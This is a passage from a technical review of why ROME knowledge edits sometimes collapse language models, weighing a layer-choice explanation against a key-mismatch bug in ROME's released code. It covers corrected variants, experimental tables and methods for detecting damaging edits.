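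Several recent editing methods nevertheless choose layers case by case, with reported gains. *HiEdit* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) trains one network to pick the layers and another to write the changes. It outperformed RLEdit, a similar editor that changes a fixed set of layers, by an average of 8.48% while altering half as many layers per edit. Eskandar and colleagues report up to 14% better average performance for their editor, LOKI. They believe they are the first to choose layers for each fact, although WilKE did so two years earlier. LOKI also protects old knowledge in a new way, so its gains can't be credited to layer choice alone. *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports mixed results for Gemma 3. Choosing layers for each input, instead of by causal tracing, raised the success rate from 95.22% to 96.00% but lowered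 generality from 93.33% to 91.09%.

*Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models* (Xu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) is the closest follow-up to WilKE and uses WilKE's layer-selection rule in an editor named MOSE. They edited Llama 3 8B with successive batches of CounterFact facts. Editing ROME's preset layer gave the weakest results, editing the layer chosen by the rule gave better ones, and editing that layer and its two neighbours gave the best. The benefit of editing three layers counts against Hu's view that changing several layers does more harm. MOSE multiplies the weight matrix by an orthogonal matrix, which keeps the matrix's norm unchanged and cannot move the weights by more than twice that norm. This makes a toxicity flash impossible, so the gain from choosing layers in MOSE must come from something other than preventing one.

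## The view that the editing code mixes two different keys

Gupta's and Yang's groups attribute these failures to a mismatch between ROME's published equation and its released code, rather than to its choice of layer. The mismatch does little harm in most edits but breaks the model in a few.

Gupta and colleagues first looked for a mathematical reason why ROME's objective would require an enormous weight change for certain facts. They found none, so they examined the code, and they reported the mismatch between keys in March 2024. Yang, Sun and colleagues reported it in June in *The Fall of ROME* (2024) and also explained why it affects so few facts.

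### Two keys in one equation

Let k again be the prefixed key for "Spain", and let u be the unprefixed key, which comes from the bare prompt, "Spain's capital city,". The released code puts u in two of the positions where the published equation has k:

| Version | Change added to W |
|---|---|
| Published equation | (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk) |
| Released code | (v − Wu)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀu) |

The keys get mixed because two separate routines compute parts of the update. One computes C⁻¹k from the averaged key k. The other runs the bare prompt to get the key u and the layer's current output Wu, then divides the required change by the dot product of u and C⁻¹k. Each routine looks reasonable on its own, and Gupta's group call the discrepancy "seemingly benign".

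The usual test of an edit can't reveal the problem. Multiply the edited matrix by u, and the denominator cancels, leaving exactly v. The bare prompt is the one that testers use to check whether the edit worked, so it always gets the value that the optimiser chose. Multiply the same matrix by k, and the result is

Wk + (v − Wu) × ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀu))

The ratio on the right is the factor by which the edit overshoots when text precedes the subject. It is close to 1 when u and k are nearly the same vector, so the edit barely overshoots, but it becomes huge when u is nearly orthogonal to C⁻¹k.

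The published equation uses the same key, k, twice in the denominator, which makes the denominator a weighted squared length that is positive for any nonzero key. The code uses two different vectors, so the denominator can be arbitrarily close to zero or even negative. If it is negative, text before the subject pushes the layer's output in the opposite direction from the one intended.

### A worked example

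Suppose keys have only two components and C is the identity matrix, so C⁻¹ has no effect. Let the prefixed key be (1, 0) and the unprefixed key be (0.01, 1). Their dot product is 0.01, so they are almost at right angles. Let r be the change in output that the edit requires, and suppose for simplicity that r is the same whichever key the program uses to compute it.

The released code multiplies r by the row (1, 0) and divides by 0.01, so it adds r × (100, 0) to the matrix. On the bare prompt, the first component of the key is 0.01, so the layer's output shifts by 100r × 0.01, which is exactly r. The model answers "Valencia", and the edit passes. When text precedes "Spain", the first component is 1, so the output shifts by 100r.

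| Keys in the update | Added to W | Shift on the bare prompt | Shift when text comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed, as released | r × (100, 0) | r | 100r |
| Prefixed only | r × (1, 0) | 0.01r | r |
| Unprefixed only | about r × (0.01, 1) | r | about 0.01r |

Using one key throughout keeps the update small, but the edit then fails on some prompts. With the prefixed key, the bare prompt receives only a hundredth of the change it needs, so the model still answers "Madrid". With the unprefixed key, the edit works on the bare prompt but fails when any text precedes it. When the two keys differ this much, no small update that uses only one of them can make the edit work in both cases.

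The hundredfold inflation also affects words unrelated to Spain. Suppose an unrelated word in the middle of a sentence has a key whose first component is 0.05. A correct edit would shift the layer's output for that word by 0.05r, which would probably not disrupt the model. The mixed edit shifts it by 5r, five times the change intended for Spain.

In *Keys to Robust Edits*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024) measured the similarity between keys in Llama 2 after correcting for C. They found this kind of unwanted overlap between the keys for different people, such as Michael Jordan and Kobe Bryant. They studied why edits fail when a user rewords the question, so their work is relevant to how an oversized update spreads, but not to what makes it oversized.

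They also found that a subject's key changes with the surrounding text. Putting 512 tokens of unrelated Wikipedia text before the prompt lowered the key's similarity to the original from 1 to between 0.2 and 0.9. In ROME's code, a similarity of 0.2 would inflate an update roughly fivefold. An ordinary change of context therefore seems too weak to produce a flash, which needs inflation by a factor in the hundreds.

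### Measuring the two halves of the fraction

Yang's group split the update into its numerator and denominator and recorded both during single edits. For each model, they compared the hard facts that had broken it against 1,000 random facts from the rest of CounterFact. The table gives the average norm of the numerator (a matrix) and the average absolute value of the denominator (a number).

| Part of the update | Facts | GPT-2 XL | GPT-J | Llama 2 7B |
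|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numerator | hard | 168.55 | 140.27 | 4.57 |
| Numerator | ordinary | 79.91 | 88.69 | 16.52 |
| Denominator | hard | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Denominator | ordinary | 9.60 | 12.78 | 2.63 |

In GPT-2 XL, the numerators differ by a factor of about two and the denominators by a factor of about 240. Dividing the average numerator by the average denominator gives an update of about 4,200 for the hard facts and 8.3 for the ordinary ones, a ratio of roughly 500. This is only an estimate, because dividing averages generally gives a different result from averaging the individual ratios, and 0.04 is a rounded figure. It is in the same range as the 409-fold difference that Gupta's group found by comparing edited weights with the originals.

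The evidence is clearer in Llama 2 7B, where the numerators are smaller for the hard facts than for the ordinary ones, so the denominator must account for all of the roughly 70-fold growth. In any model, the numerator's growth is limited because the code caps the length of the requested change at a fixed multiple of the layer's original output.

These figures show that a tiny denominator and a collapse occur together. To show that mixing the keys causes the collapse, Yang and colleagues replaced u with k throughout the program, changed nothing else, and repeated the edits. They called this version C-ROME (Consistent-ROME). The table shows the highest perplexity any single edit produced.

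| Model | Unedited | ROME, hard facts | C-ROME, hard facts | ROME, ordinary facts | C-ROME, ordinary facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 68.77 | 26,084.66 | 70.71 | 74.32 | 70.28 |
| GPT-J | 49.04 | 25,909.24 | 51.77 | 50.77 | 50.57 |
| Llama 2 7B | 33.18 | 10,574.76 | 33.20 | 36.68 | 33.55 |

This is the best evidence for the mixed-key account. The layer, the fact and the method of finding the new value all stayed the same, and the collapses disappeared in three models. The worst ordinary edits also did slightly less harm. (The peaks for GPT-2 XL and GPT-J are well below the figures of about 180,000 in the group's earlier paper. Peaks like these may well vary between runs, since the denominator is close to zero and depends on randomly generated text.)

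### Why the subject has to come first

The code mixes the keys in every edit, yet only about one CounterFact fact in 285 breaks GPT-2 XL, so something must make the two keys differ for those facts in particular. Yang's group refined their earlier observation about common opening words. In nearly all the hard facts for GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, the subject is a single token and the first token of the prompt. The only exceptions are a few GPT-J facts with subjects such as "Jackson Jackson".

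At each layer of a GPT model, attention lets a token draw only on itself and the tokens before it, so the first token can draw only on itself. Yang and colleagues found that the first token's internal vectors are quite unlike those of later tokens.

ROME reads the key at the last token of the subject. When "Spain" is a single token at the start of the prompt, the unprefixed key comes from the first position. The prefixed key is an average over runs in which other text precedes "Spain", so most or all of the vectors in that average come from later positions. The program then takes the dot product of these two keys, which come from different populations of vectors, and the result is close to zero.

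Most subjects don't have this problem. For "Danielle Darrieux", ROME reads the key at the end of the surname, where the model has already processed other tokens even if the prompt starts with her name. A one-word subject in the middle of a prompt also has tokens before it. In both cases the two keys come from later positions and are similar, so the overshoot ratio stays near 1.

To check that position was responsible, the researchers plotted the keys with t-SNE, a method that maps high-dimensional vectors onto two dimensions while mostly keeping nearby vectors together. The unprefixed keys of the hard facts formed a separate group from their prefixed keys. The first tokens of ordinary prompts, which ROME had edited without trouble, showed the same unusual distribution, and moving the subject away from the start removed it. The difference therefore comes from the position and exists before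 any editing. t-SNE distorts distances, so it is better at showing that groups are separate than how far apart they are.

The group also measured more directly how similar the first-token vectors are. At layer 17 of GPT-2 XL, the layer that ROME edits, these vectors lay an average of 0.578 from their common centre, against 13.895 for later tokens. Different opening words therefore produce vectors that are far more alike than the same words would produce later in a text. The vectors for the two kinds of token are equally spread out up to about layer 8, after which the first-token vectors rapidly move closer together. GPT-J shows the same pattern.

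Yang's group suspect that the cause is the first token's isolation, since at every layer it can interact only with itself. To test this, they examined the encoder of T5-3B, a Google model in which every token can draw on the tokens on both sides. They compared 77 first tokens with 77 later ones and found no clear difference at any layer they plotted. This fits their suspicion, but T5 differs from GPT-2 XL in many other ways, including its training. They also found no contraction in Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B or Llama 3 8B, although all three process text from left to right. They leave the cause of the contraction open and regard it as separate from the collapse.

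The account also suggests why Gupta's group, testing GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, found disabling edits in CounterFact but not in ZsRE, which they left unexplained. They listed three differences that might matter: CounterFact's facts are false, its prompts are sentences to complete instead of questions, and its facts are mostly one token long. If disabling edits depend on the subject's position in the prompt, the question form is the most likely reason, because a question such as "What is the capital of Spain?" puts several tokens before "Spain".

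Llama 2 7B's tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, puts a special marker at the start of every input, so the subject never comes first. That explains why the facts that break the GPT models don't break Llama 2. But 21 other facts do, mostly ones about names that end in a full stop. Their denominators are also tiny, and C-ROME prevents the collapse, so mismatched keys cause these failures too. Yang and colleagues say they don't know what makes the keys differ for these subjects.

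### r-ROME and p-ROME

Gupta's group wrote two corrected versions of the program. r-ROME uses the prefixed key everywhere, as the published equation requires, and p-ROME uses the unprefixed key everywhere. They tested both on GPT-J with the same 5,000 random CounterFact facts, first editing a fresh model for each fact and then making all 5,000 edits in sequence on one model. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the other three columns.

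| Edits | Version | Success | Paraphrases | Locality | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | ROME | 99.92 | 96.29 | 75.80 | 89.32 |
| Separate | r-ROME | 99.74 | 99.09 | 80.62 | 92.22 |
| Separate | p-ROME | 99.90 | 97.04 | 80.00 | 91.42 |
| In sequence | ROME | 62.43 | 59.12 | 52.05 | 57.53 |
| In sequence | r-ROME | 97.92 | 96.23 | 59.52 | 80.20 |
| In sequence | p-ROME | 99.94 | 94.05 | 52.57 | 75.64 |

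Each score compares only two answers, so guessing would score about 50%. After 5,000 sequential edits, the original ROME was not far above that on any of them, while r-ROME kept nearly all the new facts. With r-ROME, the matrix also moved away from its starting point smoothly, without the sudden jumps seen with the original code. The distance was orders of magnitude smaller, and the model kept its general abilities.

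On separate edits, r-ROME raised locality by almost five percentage points. Only about 0.4% of CounterFact facts break GPT-J, so even if locality for each of those had risen from zero to 100, the average would have risen by less than half a point. Most of the gain must therefore come from ordinary facts, for which the two keys differ moderately and the released code overshoots a little. A locality of 59.5% after the long run of edits is still poor, and Gupta's group acknowledge that slower damage continues.

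p-ROME behaves much as the worked example predicts. It does best on the exact prompt that the edit used. In the sequential run, the new answer's probability there exceeded the old answer's by an average of 95 percentage points, compared with 72 for r-ROME and 11 for the original. It does slightly worse than r-ROME on paraphrases, where other text precedes the subject. On the language tasks, p-ROME held up better than r-ROME towards the end of the run in GPT-J, but it did worse in GPT-2 XL. Gupta's group suspect that random prefixes add noise to r-ROME's edits, and that a small model like GPT-2 XL generalises too poorly to do without them.

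These results led the group to drop its earlier view that disabling edits were fundamental to ROME. The correction applies only to ROME. A fault in ROME's code does not explain why MEMIT also broke down suddenly after thousands of edits, and the published abstract of *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* still lists abrupt forgetting as a limit on both methods.

Many researchers run ROME through shared toolkits, so a mistake in the released code can affect experiments by people who never looked at it. Akshat, in *Incorporating Corrected Implementation of ROME in EasyEdit*, asked the maintainers of one such toolkit to adopt r-ROME, and they agreed to add it. But r-ROME did not fully replace the old version in research. Yan and colleagues, for example, tested ROME and r-ROME as separate methods. A result reported for "ROME" may therefore be affected by the mistake,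 and readers have to check which code produced it.

### The edits that now fail quietly

C-ROME makes the same correction as r-ROME, and Yang's group tested it on the hard facts alone. The models survived, but most of the edits didn't take. The June 2024 version of the paper gives these success rates:

| Model | Hard facts, bare prompt | Hard facts, random text first | Ordinary facts |
|---|---|---|---|
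| GPT-2 XL | 5.19% | 100% | 96.16% |
| GPT-J | 30.59% | 100% | 99.77% |
| Llama 2 7B | 18.65% | 12.70% | 91.95% |

The bare-prompt column shows the effect that the worked example illustrated with 0.01r. C-ROME stores the new value under the prefixed key, so a prompt that begins with "Spain" produces a different key and retrieves hardly any of that value. When the researchers put random text in front of the prompt at test time, the keys matched and every edit to GPT-2 XL and GPT-J succeeded. The added text did not help Llama 2, as one would expect if its mismatch has another cause.

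Paraphrase scores stayed low even with the added text. On the hard facts, they rose only from 14.3% to 16.9% in GPT-2 XL and from 30.8% to 32.9% in GPT-J, compared with 41.9% and 50.0% for ordinary facts. Matching the keys for one wording is evidently not enough for the model to recall the new fact under other wordings.

Average scores hide these failures, just as they once hid the collapses. About 19 of the 5,000 facts in the test of r-ROME should have been hard for GPT-J. At C-ROME's failure rate of 69%, about 13 of those edits would fail, or 0.27% of the total. r-ROME's actual success rate on separate edits was 99.74%, which leaves 0.26% that failed. The two figures are this close partly by luck, because the two groups scored success differently, but they show how a method can have such a high average and still fail on most of the hard facts.

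Someone who controls the software around the model can work around the problem by having a program insert a few words before every prompt that opens with an edited subject. Without those words, a user who types "Spain's capital city," into the corrected GPT-2 XL will usually still get the old answer. Nothing in that answer shows that an edit was attempted, so whoever made the edit has to test the prompt without added text to discover the failure.

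## Which explanation fits the evidence

Both accounts start from a similar observation, that ROME divides by a number close to zero when it edits "Spain's capital city" at the preset layer. Hu and colleagues blame the choice of layer, because they think the model stores the fact elsewhere. Yang's and Gupta's groups blame the code, which mixes prefixed and unprefixed keys.

The two views predict different results when only the text before the subject changes. Training determined which layer stores Spain's capital, and adding words to a prompt doesn't change that. So if storage is the problem, an edit at layer 17 should go wrong wherever "Spain" appears in the prompt, whereas if mixed keys are the problem, the edit should be safe when other text comes before "Spain".

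### Moving the subject

Yang and colleagues plotted the subjects' keys after putting random text in front of the prompts that break GPT-2 XL, and the keys moved back among those of ordinary facts. That favours the mixed-key view, but they did not report repeating the edits with the longer prompts. Benz and colleagues came closer to a direct test. Their ROME edit to "The capital of Germany is" did GPT-2 XL no harm, even though one of the prompts on Hu's list also has "Germany" as its opening word. The two prompts concern different facts, so the comparison isn't perfect.

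Yang's group also ran the test in reverse, on Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. These models add a start marker to the input, which protects them from the facts that break GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. When the researchers removed the marker, so that the subject became the first token, and made the same edits with ROME, all three models collapsed. For Llama 2 7B, even the mildest edit raised perplexity from 33 to about 16,280, and the average after an edit was about 67,400. Removing the marker doesn't change where a model stores anything, so the storage view doesn't readily explain this result.

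One objection is that the models may depend on the marker. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) examines the attention sink, the tendency of many models to direct much of their attention to the first token. In models trained with the marker always in first place, removing it eliminates the sink. The collapses Yang's group reported might therefore come from running the models in a state that never occurred in training. But the group also edited Llama 2 7B, again without the marker, on ordinary facts whose subject was the second token. Perplexity stayed between 32.8 and 37.0, so a missing marker alone doesn't make edits harmful.

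### Position and isolation

The first token differs from the others in its position information and in having no earlier tokens to draw on. To separate these two factors, Yang's group swapped the position embeddings, which tell the model where each token is. They gave the first token the second token's position embedding in the hard facts, and gave the second token the first token's in ordinary facts whose subject came second. The table shows average perplexity after a ROME edit.

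| Model | Hard facts, unchanged | Hard facts, first token given second position | Ordinary facts, unchanged | Ordinary facts, second token given first position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 19,878 | 1,398 | 68.8 | 39,715 |
| GPT-J | 28,835 | 26,978 | 49.0 | 48.7 |
| Llama 2 7B, no marker | 67,437 | 72,693 | 33.3 | 2,105 |

In GPT-2 XL, position information clearly matters. The swap made the hard facts about 14 times less damaging on average, although each still pushed perplexity above 1,000. It also caused many previously harmless edits to break the model. In GPT-J, neither swap made much difference, and in Llama 2 7B, only the second swap did.

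The models' design probably explains part of this. GPT-2 XL adds a position vector to each token at the input. GPT-J and Llama 2 use position only when attention compares one token with another. A first token can attend only to itself, so in those two models a new position number can't alter its internal vectors. The failure of the first swap there is therefore expected, and it leaves isolation as the likelier cause.

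*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) supports this. It reports that 31,887 of the 32,000 tokens in Llama 2 7B's vocabulary develop extreme internal values when they come first in a prompt. The first token can attend only to itself, so attention acts on it like a fixed matrix, which pushes almost any token towards the same extreme state.

### The flash facts on Hu's list

All the facts on Hu's lists except those about Kalajoki and Thorleif Haug have a one-word subject that opens the prompt. Hu and colleagues comment on how much the two lists overlap, but not on this pattern. They selected the facts without regard to wording, so the pattern is hard to attribute to their selection method.

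The list is also hard to explain by where the model stores facts. It covers religion, geography, companies and comic-book heroes, and there is no obvious reason for a model to store these facts in unusual layers when it stores thousands of similar ones in suitable layers. ROME edits many other CounterFact prompts about capitals and continents without trouble.

### Whether the layer could still be at fault

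Hu's group could reply that "pattern unmatch" describes how strongly a layer responds to a subject, and that text before the subject changes the response. The prefix results would then not refute their explanation, but the explanation would no longer need the claim that the fact sits in another layer. It would reduce to the observation that the bare prompt produces an abnormal key at the preset layer, which Yang's group also report. The two groups' measurements may even reflect the same thing, since a dot product shrinks when one of its vectors is very short.

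The results from C-ROME, the corrected code, are a better argument for blaming the layer. C-ROME edits the hard facts at the preset layer without a collapse, but in GPT-2 XL only about 5% of those edits work on the bare prompt. Perhaps no edit at layer 17 can change the answer to the bare prompt without breaking the model, in which case the layer is a bad place for the edit.

Gupta and colleagues' results with p-ROME, the version that uses the unprefixed key throughout, make this doubtful for GPT-J. Of 5,000 separate edits at the preset layer, 99.90% made the new answer more probable than the old one, so about five failed. About 19 of the 5,000 facts should have been hard for GPT-J. Even if all five failures were among these, p-ROME changed the answer for most of them. GPT-J also kept performing well on the language tasks during p-ROME's sequential run, so an edit at its preset layer can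 apparently succeed on the bare prompt without breaking the model. The same comparison is inconclusive for GPT-2 XL, because p-ROME failed on about 16 of the 5,000 facts and about 18 were expected to be hard.

### Why choosing another layer would help anyway

Hu's plots show that moving an edit to another layer can prevent a flash. The mixed-key view is compatible with this if the first token's abnormality develops over successive layers. The account below is an inference from several separate findings, which nobody seems to have tested together.

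In GPT-2 XL, the contraction of first-token keys that Yang's group found starts after about layer 8, and ROME edits layer 17. An edit in the first few layers would use a normal key for "Spain", so the prefixed and unprefixed keys would roughly agree and the update would stay small. This would hold whether or not those layers contain anything about Madrid. In GPT-J, the contraction sets in by layer 5, the layer ROME edits by default, which would explain why an edit at such an early layer still flashes.

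*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a likely source of the contraction. A few entries in a model's internal vectors grow thousands of times larger than the median, on very few tokens, and keep nearly the same values for every input. In GPT-2 they occur only on the starting token. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) adds that after one particular layer, the first token's vector points in almost the same direction for every input. This explanation doesn't fit all the evidence, because the Llama and Mistral models showed no contraction. However, Yang's group measured distances between keys inside the MLP, and vectors that point in the same direction can still be far apart if their lengths differ.

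The same research suggests a different reading of Hu's causal tracing, which placed the flash facts in the first five layers of GPT-2 XL. Sun and colleagues suggest that a model needs its early layers to process the first word's meaning and pass it to other tokens, before it reuses that word's vector to hold constants. If they are right, tracing any prompt that opens with "Spain" would point to early layers because the word comes first.

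The layer that tracing identifies changes with the wording of the prompt. Benz and colleagues traced the Eiffel Tower's location in GPT-2 XL with three phrasings and got layers 16, 12 and 20. They also edited Elon Musk's birthplace at layer 17, and the model gave the new answer even though tracing had identified layer 7. Repeating Hu's tracing with a few words in front of each subject would show whether the important layers shift to later ones.

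Editing an early layer may have other advantages. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) reports that ROME's edits carry over less well to reworded prompts when it edits higher layers, and links this to changes in the subject's key. WilKE's choice of layer could therefore improve its edits to ordinary facts as well, even if it hasn't found where the model stores them.

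### Subjects that end in a full stop

The 21 facts that break Llama 2 7B despite its start marker need a separate explanation. Yang and colleagues did not investigate them because they are rare.

Massive activations are a plausible explanation. In Llama 2 7B, Sun and colleagues found them on the starting token and on the first full stop or line break, from layer 2 onwards. ROME edits layer 5 of this model and reads the key at the subject's last token, which here is a full stop. Without a prefix, that full stop is usually the first in the prompt, so its vector is abnormal. The four sample prefixes that Gupta and colleagues print all end in a full stop. Adding one means the subject's full stop is no longer the first, so its vector should be ordinary. The keys with and without a prefix would then differ for much the same reason as they do for "Spain" in GPT-2 XL.

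The start marker wouldn't prevent this. *House of Cards* (2024) shows that when Llama 2 7B's input includes the start marker, the first ordinary word loses its massive activations but the first full stop keeps them.

A revised result from Yang's group supports the same conclusion. In June 2024, the group reported that C-ROME succeeded on only 12.70% of these facts when random text preceded the prompt. The later version of the paper, *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing*, gives 91.27% and lists 12.70% as the paraphrase score without added text, so the earlier figure may be a copying error. If the later figure is right, added text repairs the mismatch in Llama 2 as well.

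The explanation also has to fit the models that these edits don't harm. It fits GPT-2 XL, whose perplexity was 68.39 before the edits and never rose above 68.91 after any of them, because GPT-2 has massive activations on the starting token only. Mistral 7B is harder to explain, since Sun's group found massive activations on its punctuation too, yet the edits didn't break it. They describe Mistral's as occurring on punctuation in general and not only on the first full stop, so perhaps the subject's full stop is abnormal with or without a prefix and the keys still match. "Bandai Co., Ltd." is also hard to explain, because it contains an earlier full stop. Editing the same facts in Llama 2 13B, where only the starting token has massive activations, would be a simple test. If the explanation is right, the edits should not break that model when its marker is in place.

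### What neither account explains

Kalajoki and Thorleif Haug, the two exceptions on Hu's GPT-2 XL list, remain puzzling. In both prompts, ROME reads the key after other tokens, so the prefixed and unprefixed keys should be similar. Yang's group searched CounterFact, and in every GPT-2 XL collapse they reported, the subject was a single token at the start of the prompt. These two edits therefore probably didn't push perplexity above 1,000 in their runs. Hu's group picked the final cases by eye, and these two may have been smaller spikes or the result of unlucky random prefixes.

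The mixed-key view also predicts more collapses than Yang's group observed. If nearly all opening tokens have similar abnormal keys, editing almost any fact that opens with a one-word subject should break the model, but only about a third of the facts that GPT-3.5 wrote to this pattern broke GPT-2 XL. Tokenization could be part of the reason. The researchers asked for single-word subjects, but a tokenizer may split a word into several tokens, in which case ROME reads the key at a later position.

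### The experiment still to run

The most direct test would be to edit every fact on Hu's lists with the corrected code, at layers 17 and 5, and record the weight norms. The spikes in the norms should remain if the layer causes the flashes and vanish if the mixed keys cause them. No one appears to have published this test for the full lists.

The existing evidence is partial. Yang's published examples of edits that break GPT-2 XL include the facts about Nintendo and the iPhone, so the group's test of C-ROME, which produced no collapse, presumably included both. Gupta's group found that, over 5,000 random facts, r-ROME's updates to GPT-J were orders of magnitude smaller than the original ROME's. A random sample of that size would contain about two of Hu's nine facts on average.

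Kalajoki and Thorleif Haug would be the most informative cases in a full run, provided they still spike under the original code. If their keys already match, correcting the keys should barely change those two edits. A spike that remained after the correction would be the first good evidence for a cause other than mixed keys.

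## How to detect a damaging edit

A damaging edit passes the test for the fact it changes, so detecting one requires measuring something else. Hu's group used rollback edits to build their list of flash facts. Checks that take less compute now look more useful, because they don't need a second edit and some work before any weights change.

### The rollback test

Li and colleagues introduced the test in 2023, before anyone had reported a toxicity flash. For each question, they computed an ignore rate, the share of the other correct answers whose probability was lower after the round trip than before. A question counted as a failure if its ignore rate was more than half.

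In the harder half of the tests, the temporary answer was mostly unrelated to the correct ones. ROME's edits to GPT-2 XL succeeded 99.9% of the time, but the ignore rate and the failure rate were both about 74%. GPT-J did slightly worse, with an ignore rate of 79% and a failure rate of 78%. Seeing one answer return is therefore weak evidence that the model is back in its original state.

Restoring several correct answers together can lower the ignore rate, though sometimes with a large drop in success. When Li's group used MEMIT to restore three correct answers at once, the ignore rate on the easier questions for GPT-2 XL fell from about 50% to 5%, while success fell only from 86% to 84%. On the harder questions for GPT-J, the ignore rate fell from 72% to 4%, but success fell from almost 100% to 80%. The method requires a list of the other correct answers, which someone undoing an unfamiliar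 edit may not have.

### The 10% filter

Hu and colleagues turned the round trip into a filter for flash facts. They noticed that such facts tend to be easy to edit in and hard to edit back, so they looked for facts that met four conditions:

1. The ROME edit succeeds at a relatively high rate.
2. The rollback edit succeeds less than 10% of the time.
3. The norm of the edited matrix rises abnormally.
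4. A researcher who inspects the case by hand agrees that it is a flash.

The description doesn't explain how to compute a success rate for one fact. The paper defines its success scores as averages over many edits. If a program edits one fact once and tests it on one prompt, the result can only be 0% or 100%, so "less than 10%" would just mean that the rollback failed. Perhaps the group repeated each edit with different random prefixes or tested several wordings. The description also doesn't say how large a rise in the norm counts as abnormal.

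The filter's error rate is also unknown. Hu's group used it to clean a dataset before repeating an experiment, where a few mistakes would do little harm, but someone monitoring a deployed model needs to know how many alarms are false and how many bad edits get through. The paper doesn't report how many facts fell below 10% before the hand check, so we can't tell how often a failed rollback was a false alarm. Misses are even harder to count, because nobody inspects the norm of a flash fact whose rollback succeeds.

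### What a rollback leaves in the weights

ROME's update formula shows why a rollback is informative. The following derivation comes directly from the formula in the released code, but none of the papers on flashes seems to contain it.

As before, k is the prefixed key for "Spain", u is the unprefixed key, v is the value for "Valencia", and v₂ is the value that the optimiser finds on the way back to "Madrid". It helps to give the second half of the update its own letter:

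a = C⁻¹k / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀu)

The first edit adds (v − Wu)aᵀ to the matrix. Since aᵀu is 1, the edited matrix returns exactly v for the bare prompt. The rollback edit starts from that matrix and has to change its output from v to v₂, so it adds (v₂ − v)aᵀ. Together, the two changes come to

(v₂ − Wu)aᵀ

As with the published equation, the value for "Valencia" cancels out. The norm of what remains is the length of the error in the recovered value, v₂ − Wu, multiplied by the length of a. A tiny denominator inflates the original edit by lengthening a, so it inflates this remainder too. With an error of length 0.5, the two edits leave a change of norm 0.5 if a has length 1, and 50 if a has length 100.

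This assumes that C, the keys and the prefixes stay the same. The program estimates C only once, and the key for a given text depends on parts of the model that come before W, so the edit doesn't affect either of them. The prefixes could change, though, because the model generates them. Suppose that the program draws new ones for the rollback and gets a₂ instead of a. The remaining change is then

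(v₂ − Wu)a₂ᵀ + (v − Wu)(a − a₂)ᵀ

When the denominator is close to zero, slightly different prefixes could halve it, which would make a₂ about twice as long as a. The second term would then be as large as the original edit, even if the optimiser had recovered the old value perfectly. With an ordinary denominator, new prefixes barely change a, so the term stays small.

The formula guarantees that "Spain" retrieves v₂ on the bare prompt, so it doesn't explain why rollbacks so often failed in Hu's tests. The likely reason is that the tokens after "Spain" also pass through the edited matrix, and a flash can shift the layer's output for them by a large multiple of v − Wu. That shift may favour "Valencia", which would help the first edit succeed. During the rollback, the optimiser has to find a value that produces "Madrid" in a model that is already broken, and the rollback then shifts the later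 tokens again. This explanation is also an inference, and nobody appears to have tested it.

The algebra also shows that anyone who can see the update does not need a rollback. The norm of the first edit is the length of v − Wu times the length of a, so an abnormally long a is already visible there. The second edit only adds information about how well the optimiser can reverse the first.

### Rollbacks that succeed in a broken model

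A rollback can also pass its test while the model stays broken. In *On Reversibility as Language Model Behavioral Property in Parametric Knowledge Editing*, Caddeo, Sanguinetti and Atzori (2026) edited one CounterFact fact at a time, reversed the edit with the same method, and reset the model before editing the next. They examined whether the model's behaviour returned to normal, regardless of its weights. They counted an edit or rollback as successful if the intended answer became more probable than the alternative.

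The table shows their results for ROME. Each perplexity ratio is the edited model's perplexity on 1,000 sentences divided by the original model's, so 1 means no change.

| Measure | GPT-2 XL, after edit | GPT-2 XL, after rollback | GPT-J, after edit | GPT-J, after rollback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 100% | 99.9% | 100% | 99.9% |
| Locality | 75.6% | 78.4% | 79.0% | 83.9% |
| Median perplexity ratio | 1.00008 | 1.00008 | 1.00010 | 1.00038 |
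| 95th percentile of the ratio | 1.00038 | 1.00046 | 1.00049 | 1.00192 |
| Largest ratio | 80,459 | 3,834 | 1,204 | 1,229,461 |

Nearly every rollback succeeded, and locality improved. But 0.4% of the GPT-2 XL models had collapsed (a perplexity above 1,000) after the edit, and the rate was the same after the rollback. The p-value in the paper's significance test for success matches a difference of exactly one case, which implies that one of roughly 1,000 rollbacks failed. About four models were collapsed after their rollbacks, so at least three of them must have been counted as successes.

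This seems to conflict with Hu's finding that flash facts are hard to roll back, but the two groups measured success differently. Hu's group required the model to produce the original answer. Caddeo and colleagues only compared the probabilities of two answers, and a model that writes nonsense can still assign a higher probability to "Madrid" than to "Valencia". A rollback test therefore needs Hu's stricter standard to catch a flash.

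Rolling back an edit can also make the damage much worse. No GPT-J model had a perplexity ratio above 1,204 after the edits, but one reached about 1.2 million after its rollback, which therefore multiplied its perplexity by at least 1,000. New prefixes with a smaller denominator could have caused this, although the paper doesn't identify the cause. It reports no collapses with MEMIT.

### The size of the update

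The norm of the update takes the least compute of any signal that uses the whole edit. ROME's update is a column vector times a row vector, so its L2 norm is the product of their lengths. The program computes both vectors before it changes the matrix, so it can cancel the edit if the product is too large.

Gupta and colleagues measured this norm for 5,000 individual edits to GPT-J and plotted it against how repetitive the edited model's text was. The edits formed two clusters, and the smaller one had far larger updates. When the group then used ROME to edit many facts in sequence, the model collapsed at a fact from the smaller cluster. Measuring the norm of a single edit on a fresh model can therefore help researchers identify a fact that would later make the model collapse during a long sequence of edits.

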